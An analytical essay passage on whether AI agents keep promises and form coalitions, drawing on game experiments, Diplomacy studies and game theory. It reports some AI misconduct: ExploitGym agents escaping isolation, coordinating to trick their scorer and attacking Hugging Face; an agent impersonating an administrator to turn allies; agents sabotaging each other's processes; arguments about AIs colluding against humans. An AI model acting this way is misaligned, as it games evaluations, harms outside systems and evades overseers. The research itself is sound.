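The Llama agents in the diner's dilemma broke their word almost every time, but in a way that benefited everyone. They announced that they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, earning 2.99 each on average, close to the 3 that full cooperation yields. The GPT-5.2 agents broke their word nearly as often in the same game, but they promised to order the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one. They earned 2. Counting broken promises makes the two groups look the same, even though only the Llama agents cooperated. Yet the Llama agents rated each other's trustworthiness at only 1.1 out of 5.

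Agents can also become honest without becoming cooperative. In the diner's dilemma, Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round and only 6% in the second. They kept ordering the expensive dish but stopped lying about it. In the public goods game, both GPT-5.2 and Claude went from breaking nearly all their announcements to breaking fewer than one in ten. Claude's average earnings rose from 5 to 6.1, out of a possible 7.5, as its agents contributed more. GPT-5.2's average earnings ended at 5.03, barely above the 5 that players get when nobody contributes.

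An agent that warns an ally it will break its promise does not help stop an aggressor, but the warning still has some value because the ally knows not to rely on the agent's help.

### Models that read promises differently

Shi and colleagues also put an agent built on one model into a group of four agents built on another. When the others announced that they would order the cheap dish, a Llama agent tended to order it too, as if the announcements were commitments. GPT-5.2 and Claude agents treated announcements as non-binding and ordered the expensive dish whatever Llama agents announced.

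Llama earned much less than the other agents as a result. When it announced first, it earned 0.82 per round among four GPT-5.2 agents, which earned 2.37 each, and 0.02 among four Claude agents, which earned 2.62. Although announcing last gave it the most information, it did even worse in that position, presumably because it had more false announcements to believe. The gaps lasted all ten rounds. They were much smaller in the public goods game, never more than 0.45, so this kind of exploitation depends on a game in which one player's trust directly increases the others' earnings.

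Groups that mixed Claude and GPT-5.2 had no such gap. In the first round, agents of both models usually announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they truthfully announced the expensive dish, and their trust ratings for each other had risen from about 1.3 to about 4 out of 5. They earned 2 each throughout, so the ratings measured how predictable their partners were rather than how helpful.

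*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that non-binding messages make agents' behavior more stable. Its models exchanged one short message of this kind before each round of a repeated game, and in one version each model represented a nation. Such messages may well make agents easier to predict, but stable behavior isn't necessarily cooperative, since the Claude and GPT-5.2 agents settled into mutual defection.

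Agents from different developers would therefore need to agree on what counts as a promise before they could rely on one. States settle much of this in treaties, though often vaguely. Shi and colleagues did not test whether explicitly telling the agents what announcements mean would remove the mismatch, which seems the obvious first step.

### Promises in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy resembles an alliance more closely than a shared restaurant bill does. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules. Seven players, each a European power, compete for a majority of 34 supply centres. They negotiate in private between moves, and their agreements are not binding. Players need each other's help to advance, but one player's gain is another's loss.

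AI agents first played the board game Diplomacy well in 2022, when Meta introduced Diplodocus and Cicero. Diplodocus played a version without conversation. In one game described in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), it moved into one of Austria's home centres early, which experienced players would often regard as an act of war, and finished in an extremely strong position. Cicero negotiated in ordinary language and matched human players, although a later analysis credited this more to its strategy than to its negotiating. In the same year, DeepMind researchers built agents that could agree on contracts about their next moves. Agents that broke the contracts took advantage of those that trusted them, but they gained much less when the other players punished contract-breakers.

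Those agents needed special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that lets ordinary language models play Diplomacy, and used it to track the promises of four of them. Each model played France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promise in France's messages, choosing the clearest if there were several. A second copy compared that promise with France's next set of orders, and counted it as broken if France violated it directly or indirectly or failed to act.

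By this measure, the models broke between 35.2% of their promises (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51.2% (Kimi K2). The rates differed more between kinds of promise than between models:

| France's promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi K2 | Mistral Small | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to interfere | 10.4% | 29.9% | 23.2% | 25.3% |
| Not to attack | 18.9% | 49.3% | 28.7% | 34.1% |
| To join an attack | 59.8% | 61.6% | 78.1% | 62.3% |
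| To support another player's units | 65.8% | 71.8% | 76.0% | 74.4% |

The models mostly kept promises to leave others alone but broke most of their promises to help. This is discouraging for alliances against an aggressor, which depend on help. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models readily promise what is easy to do and break the promises that would limit them most.

Part of the difference may come from mistakes in giving orders. A player can keep a promise not to attack by doing nothing, but to support an ally it has to give a valid order at the right moment. The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders, and support orders were particularly likely to be invalid. A model that tried to help but got the order wrong would probably have counted as betraying its ally.

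The judging adds more uncertainty. When Duffy and colleagues gave the same 50 messages to three copies of GPT-4o, the copies agreed 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. Copies of one model may also make the same mistakes. Each model played eight games, always as France and mostly against weak opponents, so the ranking of the four models could easily change. The gap between promises to help and promises to stand aside is more convincing because it appears in all four models.

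The study's other results may help explain why agents keep or break their word. As models gained supply centres, nearly all came to regard the other players as enemies. This resembles Leeds's finding that states fail their allies more often after their own power has changed. But negotiation may restrain a strong player. OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with the others even as its army grew. It scored clearly higher than Kimi K2 in games without negotiation, but only slightly higher in games with it. Duffy and colleagues suspect that friendly relations made o3 reluctant to take its allies' territory.

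They also tested how easily an isolated player could break up a coalition. Every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and the model playing Turkey had one round of talks to change their minds. Inserting a fake administrator's command into its messages worked best, succeeding 31% of the time, while lies succeeded 11% of the time and appeals to reason or fairness did little. The targets were all copies of Mistral Small, a small model from 2025, and stronger models may resist such tricks better. States face nothing quite like this risk, in which an enemy can make an ally change sides by impersonating the ally's superior.

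### How trust grows and breaks

An ally also has to decide how closely to watch its partner. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures this with a game in which four agents try to escape from a room with a four-part password. Each agent knows one part and can pay a coin to check another for itself. An agent that volunteers a wrong password dies. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random, so endless checking is dangerous too.

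Three of the agents were copies of the model under test, and Chen scripted the fourth to be right or wrong in particular games. The table shows how many checks the three copies made per game. For comparison, the first column gives the figures for copies with no memory of earlier games.

| Model | No memory | Partner always right | Partner wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
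| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The four larger models learned to trust a reliable partner and cut their checks by roughly 60% to 85%. When the partner made one early mistake, Opus and GPT-5.1 cut their checks by less, Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't cut them at all, and Sonnet checked no more often than it did with a perfect partner. When the partner failed twice after several good games, Opus and Sonnet went back to checking the whole team more, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro focused their added checks on the partner that had failed.

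Trust recovered more slowly than it had formed, and the timing of failures mattered more than their number. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at a partner that had failed twice in a row, but only 24% at one whose two failures were far apart, even though the second failure was more recent. That 24% was about the same as with no history.

Suspicion hurt Gemini 2.5 Flash, which never learned to trust and did worst in every scenario with failures. In 99% of cases, it died because nobody had volunteered, not because somebody had trusted a wrong answer. A coalition could fail in the same way if its members keep checking each other while an aggressor advances.

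Chen's experiment suggests that a traitor could avoid lasting suspicion by spacing out its small betrayals so that they don't look like a pattern. But the partner in it made mistakes that it had nothing to gain from, so the experiment does not show how well models would detect a traitor.

### A common effort without a treaty

In July 2026, many agents worked together outside any game. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and meant to keep them isolated from each other, but some found a place in a shared system where they could leave messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing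 AI models.

Many of the ExploitGym tasks were impossible by accident, and the cooperation began when an agent with one of these tasks asked the others for ideas. Soon the agents with impossible tasks shared the aim of tricking the program they believed would score their work. About ten hours later, the first agent handed its notes to a newer one that had the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent divided the work among hundreds of others and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face.

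Agents didn't have to promise anything to join the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that, of 100 agents that joined in its busiest hour, 97 wanted access to the scoring program or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions to their tasks or records of other agents' attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about a fifth before an early breakthrough to more than 90% afterwards. One agent reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that its peers were doing it and it should continue. At least one other recognised the attack as malicious and refused to join.

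The agents developed rules as they went along, which let them put a hold on shared equipment or veto a plan. When the agent responsible for a shared file disappeared, a teammate looked up what others had done in similar situations, announced a countdown and replaced the file only when nobody objected. The missing agent later returned and thanked the teammate. The rules did not always work. Another agent gave its peers only about 40 seconds to veto a plan before going ahead. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, though at least one apparently trusted a signature without checking it.

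Some agents gave up their own chances of success for the group. Several experiments required a volunteer to risk failing its own task, and agents recruiting volunteers looked for others with little budget left. One agent promised to volunteer, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another urged it to honour the commitment. The first agent noted in its reasoning that its gut was against volunteering, but that fairness and the value to the others favoured going ahead, and it concluded, "We'll honor." Wijk and colleagues did not establish whether it followed through. Like other volunteers, it also believed that an earlier mistake had probably ruined its own score, so it may have had little to lose by making the promise.

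Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding, although agents preferred work that would also help with their own tasks. The researchers had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and they warn that the agents' analysis may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was.

The agents had little reason to betray each other, because a trick that fooled the scoring program could work for all of them and one agent's success did not lower another's score. Their effort shows that agents can organise quickly around a common aim without a treaty or an enforcer, but not that they would stand by each other if they could gain by deserting. Their cooperation had also lasted only a few days when most of the important coordinators stopped running on 12 July, apparently because something outside the group shut them down.

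The agents' shared origin may explain their behaviour. About 95% of them were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI. They often understood messages that were too terse for an outsider, perhaps because they were similar models working on similar tasks. An OpenAI researcher also mentioned that the agents had in some cases been trained to collaborate with other agents. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so it is unclear how much this training, the shared origin and the common aim each contributed.

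Shi and colleagues' results suggest that shared origin is not enough to keep agents honest with each other. Five copies of GPT-5.2 lied to each other in almost every round of the diner's dilemma, where each could gain at the others' expense. Shared origin may still help when the agents' interests already match. Five Claude agents earned the maximum of 5 in the weakest-link game, but when an agent built on GPT-5.2 or Llama replaced one of them, the other four earned between 3.7 and 4.8. This drop may be due more to how GPT-5.2 and Llama play the game than to the mix of models, since groups made up entirely of either model did much worse than the Claude groups. A better test would give copies of one model opposing goals and give models from several developers the same goal.

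### Why these rates do not compare with those for states

States have kept about two-thirds of the alliance promises that wars tested, and the Diplomacy models kept between half and two-thirds of their promises. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that AI agents are slightly worse allies than states.

A treaty usually sets conditions, and governments may negotiate it for months and then wait decades for a war to test it. In the diner's dilemma, an agent must make an announcement every round and can break it a moment later. How a study defines a broken promise can by itself greatly change the measured reliability, as it did for states when Leeds and colleagues counted only what allies had actually promised. A similar correction for AI agents would not count Llama's unexpectedly cheap dinners as betrayals, and it would distinguish an agent that announces a contribution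 of five tokens and contributes four from one that contributes nothing.

Some promises fail because the agent could never have kept them. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies such promises, including those in which an agent agrees to do something at a time when it will no longer be running. A state can also promise more help than it can give, but it usually still exists when the promise comes due.

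The instructions differ as well. Shi and colleagues told every agent to maximise its own outcome, and Diplomacy rewards players for outmanoeuvring each other. No government has such a simple goal. Small changes in wording can also have large effects. Duffy and colleagues urged Mistral Small to play more aggressively, which cut the share of its orders that left a unit in place from 59% to 24%. They did not report whether the wording also affected its promises, but it probably did.

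The difference in stakes may matter most. A model that loses a game loses nothing it owns, while a government that abandons an ally may face the aggressor alone the following year. This could make models more careless with their promises than states, or more willing to keep them, since they also lose nothing by being loyal. Wars also test an unrepresentative sample of states' promises, because aggressors prefer to attack weak alliances, whereas the experiments test every promise the researchers identify.

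Shi and colleagues warn against using their rates as estimates of deception in deployed systems. Both they and Duffy and colleagues tested models older than the best ones at the end of 2026, which may behave differently. A fairer comparison with states would give agents a written pact with conditions, change their relative strength after they signed it, and let an aggressor choose whom to attack. Researchers could then judge the allies' conduct by the rule that Leeds and colleagues applied to states.

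## Whether pacts between two agents extend to a coalition against an aggressor

Most of the theory in the earlier sections concerns two agents, but stopping an expansionist power usually takes more than two. A pact that works for a pair can fail in a larger group, because each member has more allies to doubt and more chances to leave the work to others. The aggressor also has more members it could try to bribe.

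### When every ally is needed

In the first section's alliance example, a state joined only if its ally was more than 62.5% reliable. Suppose now that the aggressor is so strong that every member has to fight, and that each ally keeps its word nine times out of ten. An agent with four allies can expect all of them to stand firm with probability

0.9<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.66,

so it joins. With five allies the probability is 0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.59, so it stays out, although no ally has become less reliable. The others can do the same sum. A coalition of five would therefore fight, and a coalition of six would not.

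With ten allies, each would have to be more than 95% reliable. States have kept about two-thirds of the promises that wars tested, so even two of them would fall short, since the chance that both would keep their promises is about 0.45 (0.67<sup>2</sup>).

This arithmetic assumes that allies fail independently, which copies of one model may not do. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which agents that could talk to each other all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. If five allies always act alike, the chance that all of them stand firm is 0.9 instead of 0.59. Similar allies therefore make a coalition more reliable when it needs every member, but they are less able to make up for each other's failures when it needs only some of them.

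### "All or none" and "any three"

An agent avoids fighting alone if its program fights only when enough others will, but the number required still matters. Suppose there are four agents, and any three can stop the aggressor. As before, an agent gets 8 if it fights in a successful coalition, 9 if it stays out while the others succeed, and 5 if no coalition forms.

Under an "all or none" clause, the agents fight only if all four have signed. An agent that refuses to sign gets a payoff of 5 instead of 8, so no agent gains by free-riding. But a single holdout, whether stubborn, bribed or unable to prove what code it runs, leaves everyone with 5. If each agent has a 10% chance of being unable to sign, the coalition forms only 66% of the time.

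Under an "any three" clause, the coalition can form despite one holdout, so with the same 10% risk it forms 95% of the time. However, each agent would now prefer to be the holdout, because if the other three sign, the fourth gets 9 by staying out and 8 by joining.

How much harm this does depends on the reward for staying out. Suppose the agents decide separately, and each signs with probability *q*. Signing pays 3 more than having no coalition if at least two of the other three sign. Staying out pays 4 more if all three do. An agent is indifferent between the two when

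3(3*q*² − 2*q*³) = 4*q*³,

which gives *q* = 0.9. The coalition then forms about 95% of the time, so buck-passing does little damage. But if staying out while the others win is worth 14, perhaps because the victors exhaust themselves, *q* falls to 0.6 and the coalition forms only 48% of the time.

The agents could instead choose three of them to fight and have the fourth pay each fighter 0.25. Everyone would then get 8.25, more than if all four fought. But the fourth has no reason to pay if the others will fight anyway. To make it pay, the other three would have to refuse to fight unless it signed, and a single holdout could again block the coalition.

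Proof-based programs can also cooperate in groups. Andrew Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* states a theorem for three agents, each of which checks, in effect, that a convincing argument for everyone cooperating would lead everyone to cooperate. This is close to an "all or none" clause and presumably has the same weakness.

Punishing a deserter is also harder in a group. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which B and C can each cooperate, which gives all three agents 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. A can take 3 from either B or C and give it to the other. If B and C both cooperate and A punishes nobody, each agent gets 6, but B could get 11 by defecting alone. Defecting leaves B worse off only if A fines B and C defects too, which reduces B's payoff to 5. But A then sees two defectors, and if it mistakenly fines C, which was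 only retaliating, C gets 5 and B still gets 11.

The shared list of random numbers described earlier solves this by letting A see who defected first. The programs can work without the list in this game, because each agent's choice adds or removes a fixed amount whatever the others do. Few wars are likely to be this simple, since one ally's help is often worth more when another ally also fights.

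### Why any division can be outbid

Allies also have to agree on how to share what they win or save. Suppose A, B and C have 100 units to divide, and any two can impose a division on the third. A and B agree to take 50 each. C, which would get nothing, offers B 60 and keeps 40. A then offers C 50, which is better than 40, and keeps 50. B would now get nothing, so it makes a new offer.

No division ends this. In any split, somebody gets a positive amount, say *z*. The other two can always cut that agent out and share *z* between them, which makes both better off. Buterin (2020), in *Coordination, good and bad*, describes majority games as inherently unstable for this reason. (Vitalik Buterin is a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum.)

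A binding pact stops the bidding. If A and B irrevocably commit to 50 each, B can no longer accept an offer from C. This makes the alliance more stable, but it also makes being in the first pair extremely important. If each pair is equally likely to form and splits the 100 evenly, an agent is included two times out of three and can expect about 33 units. An agent that makes the first offer could therefore propose to keep 66 and give its partner 34, and a partner afraid of being left out would accept.

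States can usually reopen such bargains, which makes their coalitions less stable but gives the loser some hope. An agent permanently shut out of a binding pact has less to lose by fighting or joining an aggressor.

### Pacts that go to war by mistake

An automatic promise to fight removes the fear of abandonment, but it can make entrapment worse. A program that goes to war whenever an ally reports an attack cannot hesitate the way governments tied to reckless allies could before 1914.

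Say that ten agents promise to fight if any one of them reports an attack, and each has a 1% chance per year of reporting one by mistake. The chance of an accidental war is then

1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.096,

or almost 10% a year. Requiring independent reports from two members cuts it to about 0.4%. But waiting for a second report takes time, and copies of one model might misread the same event in the same way.

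AI agents have mistaken conflicting instructions for hostility. Anthropic gave three copies of a model access to the same server and told each to rewrite a program there in a different language, without telling them about each other. With every model tested, the copies quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed each other's processes, and in some cases disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Under an automatic pact, an attack disguised this way could lead a whole coalition to retaliate against an innocent agent.

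Newer models were more likely to end these conflicts in a truce. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 98% of 120 runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. But the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace. If allies were bound to respond automatically to an attack, that first lockout might have started a war before the agents could agree to a truce.

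The obvious remedy is to make the pact's conditions precise. The pact could specify what counts as an attack, what evidence proves it and how large the response may be, and it could exclude members that provoked the attack. Unlike a treaty, a program can apply such conditions exactly as written.

This also makes the conditions easy to exploit. Suppose the pact applies when a member loses at least 10% of its computing power in one attack. An aggressor that has read the pact can take 9% at a time, and five such thefts leave the victim with 62% of its original power. The allies could count losses over several years, or respond at random to smaller thefts. If an aggressor gains 9 units from a theft and would lose 50 from a response, responding to 20% of thefts makes its expected loss 10, which is more than it gains. But random responses would also punish some honest mistakes, and no list of conditions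 will cover every kind of attack.

### Racing to commit first

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that agents able to bind themselves may rush to do so before they have thought carefully. The standard illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins because the other then has to swerve, but if both do this at once, they crash.

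The "any three" clause creates the same race. Once one agent binds itself to staying out, the other three form the coalition, because each of them is now needed and gets 8 by joining instead of 5. If two agents bind themselves at the same time, no coalition can form.

Kokotajlo also imagines two AI systems that each commit early to punishing anyone who bullies them. They define a fair bargain slightly differently, so each regards the other's reasonable request as bullying. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war. Neither wanted war, but each had a reason to commit before it knew about the other, because others would then have to adapt to its commitment.

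People rarely do this, and capable AI agents might be at least as sensible. Kokotajlo replies that an agent can bind itself far more firmly than a person can, by changing its code, and that some AI bullies may be harder to retaliate against. He describes his claims as strong but weakly held, and he is not certain that the problem is large.

A mandatory delay could help. Agents would publish commitments that became binding only after a set period, and until then each could withdraw after seeing what the others had published. But agents would probably then compete to confirm last, and an aggressor could attack during the delay.

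A forum post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, proposes limiting the damage instead. Two agents each commit to a share of a pie before seeing the other's commitment, and each promises a measured punishment if the other takes too much. In the post's example, both demand 51%. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%. They end up with 47% each, so a small disagreement loses them 6% of the pie rather than all of it.

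The post originally argued that no rational agent would need to hurry to commit, because it could refuse to look at a rival's commitment before making its own. Its author later found a possibly fatal flaw in this argument. An agent may do better by yielding to a rival that bound itself without knowing anyone would yield, which would again give agents a reason to commit rashly. The measured punishment is still a good idea for allies whose demands differ slightly, but it does not help much against an aggressor that demands everything.

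### What the aggressor can do with the same tools

If allies publish their pact to show they are committed, the aggressor can read it too. It can look for an attack that falls just outside the conditions, or for the member whose desertion would do the most damage. It has to turn only one of the four agents to break an "all or none" pact, while an "any three" pact fails only if two defect, though one of them may do so without any inducement.

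Research on blockchains has studied this kind of bribery in detail, because a blockchain also depends on most of its members following an agreed rule. The best-known scheme is the "P + epsilon" attack. One version appears in *[LINK] The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)*, where 99 players each choose to cooperate or defect, and an outside attacker succeeds if most of them defect. The attacker promises a bribe to anyone who defects, but only if the attack fails. With a bribe of 11, the payoffs become:

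| | Player cooperates | Player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack fails** | 10 | 0, or 11 with the bribe |
| **Attack succeeds** | −1 | 9 |

Without the bribe, players who expect the attack to fail cooperate. With it, a player does better by defecting whether it expects the attack to fail (11 rather than 10) or to succeed (9 rather than −1). If the players believe the offer, they all defect, the attack succeeds and the attacker pays nothing.

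Commenters noticed an exception when the other 98 players split evenly. The last player then decides the outcome, and it gets 10 by cooperating but only 9 by defecting. The trick should be much less effective in a small alliance, where each member's choice often decides the outcome.

Large alliances are more exposed to bribery. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) shows that an attacker can make each small member's choice barely affect whether the attack succeeds, so buying a majority costs less than earlier estimates suggested. Suppose a member loses 3 if its coalition fails. The bribe has to exceed 3 if the member's desertion would certainly cause the failure, but only 0.03 if the desertion has a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing it. Buying 51 members at the lower rate would cost little more than 1.5, about half the bribe needed for a single member whose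 desertion would be decisive.

*Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2024) distinguishes bribes paid for following the attacker's instructions from bribes paid only if the attack succeeds. The second kind has a weakness, because each traitor has to rely on the others to desert too, and so traitors face the same doubts about each other as allies do.

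A traitor also has to trust the aggressor to pay. Soóki-Tóth and Seres (2025) study blockchain contracts that largely remove this worry by checking cryptographically that a member has broken the rules and then releasing the bribe automatically. The technology that lets honest agents hold each other to a pact would therefore also let an aggressor hire traitors it has never met. However, the contract requires proof of the betrayal. A forbidden digital signature is easy to verify, but an ally's failure to send help would be harder to prove.

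According to Ethereum Blog's *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015), deposits make members more expensive to bribe, because the bribe has to exceed the deposit they would lose and not just the payment for a single round. The attacker must then convince everyone that it could pay that much. Members could also agree to cooperate with probability 0.6 and defect with probability 0.4. In a large group the majority still cooperates, so the attack fails and the attacker has to pay everyone who appeared to defect. An alliance could use this strategy only if about 60% of its members were enough to win and those who pretended to defect came back.

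The hardest offer for a defender to resist may be one to merge with the aggressor. Suppose that an aggressor has 45 units of computing power and three defenders have 20 each. The defenders together outweigh the aggressor by 60 to 45, but if one of them merges with it, the merged agent outweighs the other two by 65 to 40. The aggressor could promise to devote 30 of the 105 units they would control after defeating the others to that defender's goal, which is 10 more than the defender has now. The other two could match this only by giving up 5 units each, whereas the aggressor's extra 10 would come from the 40 it plans to take from them.

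A state that sides with an aggressor has to worry about being its next victim. An AI agent that merges with the aggressor avoids much of that worry, because the successor would pursue part of the agent's goal for as long as it existed. This makes bandwagoning more attractive for AI agents than it has been for states. The defenders' best protection is to bind themselves to each other before the aggressor offers one of them a merger.

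### Which side the agents would take

Some people hope that humans could control powerful AI systems by playing them off against each other. If several systems each want something different, none has an obvious reason to protect the others. Thane Ruthenis argues against this in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.)

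Ruthenis thinks such systems might well cooperate by reading each other's code or building a joint successor, but the argument doesn't depend on this. They would also communicate with each other much faster than with humans. Ruthenis compares humans to a tribe whose land two rival colonial powers want. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one power trick the other. The two powers then meet many times, without the tribe, before they next talk to it. The offer leaks, the second power makes the first a better one, and the two agree to exploit the tribe together, even though they hate each other more than they hate the tribe.

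The first commenter disputes both the forecast and the history. They argue that AI systems which partly share human values would form a natural coalition around those values, and that misaligned systems might form a counter-coalition, somewhat like the Allies and the Axis. On the history, they say that colonial powers mostly fought each other and local peoples chose sides. When Ruthenis asks how often the colonised ended up better off, the commenter answers that outcomes varied a great deal and that the Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot, which suggests that the choice of ally mattered.

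The history supports the commenter's view on whether colonisers cooperated, but it is not very reassuring for the weaker party. The hoped-for coalition also requires partly aligned systems to exist and recognise each other. If agents cannot reliably identify one another's goals, a misaligned system has a strong incentive to claim membership.

Another commenter doubts that the systems would get to negotiate, because developers can give each one a single task and erase its memory afterwards. That would make conspiracy much harder. But the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were also supposed to be isolated from each other.

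### Whether the defenders can agree in time

Ruthenis's point about speed matters for alliances against an aggressor too. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have drafted a model of whether the first powerful AI system to appear would defeat all later ones. It depends on three lengths of time: how long an attack takes to prepare, how long a defence takes, and how far the defender lags behind the attacker. The first attacker prevails if

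attack time < lag + defence time.

If an attack takes 30 days, a defence takes 3 days, and the defender is 15 days behind, the defence is ready on day 18 and the attack fails. If the defender is 60 days behind and the attack takes 6 days, the defender loses before it can do anything.

The model contains no alliances, but they are easy to add if no defender can hold out alone. The longer the defenders then take to agree, the worse their position. In the first example, they have 12 days to negotiate, verify each other's programs and bind themselves. Governments would struggle to conclude a treaty in that time, whereas agents with a standard pact ready might need only minutes. Fast agreement could decide the outcome when the margin is a few days. It cannot help in the second example, because the defenders would have nothing to agree about until the attack was over.

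Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also argue that larger numbers favour defence. An attacker that wants sole control has to divide its effort and win a separate race against every rival. It may not know whether it is ahead, and a failed attack could bring sanctions or retaliation. This argument assumes that one prepared defender can survive alone, because a coalition that needs all its members has to wait until the slowest is ready.

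The paper assumes that the systems do not bargain, mainly because a leader could still gain by attacking after it had won concessions. Binding promises between agents would remove this reason, and the paper accepts that bargaining would tend to let several powers survive. But the aggressor can negotiate quickly too, and it might offer to merge with one defender before the defenders have finished signing their own agreement.

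### What language models do in larger groups

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested how a third agent affects the risk of war. In each period, every agent chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. From best to worst, an agent's possible outcomes were attacking while the others did nothing, peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Chupilkin ran each version of the game 80 times, 20 each with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

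| Version | Games that ended in war | Wars with more than one attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 65% | 52% |
| Three agents | 81.3% | 78.5% |
| Two agents that could send messages | 42.5% | 21% |
| Two agents that knew the game lasted ten periods | 100% | 65% |

Agents were more aggressive in games with a third agent. Based on Chupilkin's counts, 49% of agents attacked in the two-agent games and 62% in the three-agent games. A third agent would make war more likely even without this increase, because one more agent might attack. Sonnet never started a war in the basic two-agent version, but 30% of its three-agent games ended in war.

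The messages were not binding, but they seem to have reduced the number of wars. Nearly all the wars began in the first period, and the agents apparently saw each other's messages only in later periods, so much of the reduction must have come from expecting to be able to talk. Most of the remaining wars had a single attacker, so talking reduced mutual first strikes more than one-sided betrayal.

Chupilkin did not test messages with three agents, which would have been the most useful test of coalitions. The agents also had no way to form an alliance or defend each other. The experiment shows that larger groups of these models are less peaceful when each agent acts alone. This makes a working pact more necessary but gives little evidence about whether they could keep one.

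Models favour balancing when asked for advice. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) gave seven models from 2024 100 scenarios about alliances. In each, the model advised a country either to balance against a threat or to do something else, such as bandwagon or pass the buck. All seven mostly recommended balancing, but the result is less decisive than it looks because every question offered balancing while the alternatives varied between questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended buck-passing more often than the other models did when advising China, Britain or Russia.

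In the geopolitical simulations in *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), models rarely cited the need to balance power as a reason for their actions and generally favored stability and low risk. An agent like this might support an alliance in principle but hesitate to fight for it.

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied whether coalitions hold together. Six agents, two each from GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, sorted themselves into teams to answer questions. In each round an agent could move to another team. The researchers called the teams stable if no agent chose to move, and stopped after 30 rounds if the teams were still not stable.

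With an ordinary prompt, 41.8% of the 400 attempts ended in stable teams. Asking the agents to reason step by step raised this to 58.4%, and a prompt that guided them through each team's skills, expected results and coordination costs raised it to 73.2%. The improvement came largely from more consistent answers. When asked the same question again, agents gave the same answer 64% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 86% with the guided one. In one failed attempt, an agent repeatedly joined and left the same team.

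These agents were not betraying anyone. They were changing their minds for no good reason, which would be nearly as harmful in a war. The doubts compound here too. Guo and colleagues calculated a minimum chance of stability by multiplying together the consistency of about five close decisions and ten easy ones, then allowing for the chance that consistent agents still fail to settle:

0.86<sup>5</sup> × 0.98<sup>10</sup> × 0.90 ≈ 0.35.

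The agents did about twice as well as this, so treating every choice as a separate risk was too pessimistic, at least for these teams. All-Claude teams were stable 81.2% of the time, but mixed teams answered more questions correctly. An alliance may also have to choose between members that understand each other and members with different strengths. The models date from 2024, and no agent had anything to gain by deserting its team at a critical moment.

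Newer models coordinate better in large groups, though not always by working together. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game in 12 hours. As the groups grew, the share of proposed changes to the shared code that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents completed fell steeply. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided most conflicts between changes by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files widely and completed most of their changes. However, *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports that stronger models can worsen the collective outcome when agents compete for scarce resources.

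A coalition also has to pool what its members know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision in which the facts they all shared pointed to the wrong choice, while facts known only to individual members pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. So if only one member of a coalition had evidence of a traitor, it might fail to persuade the rest.

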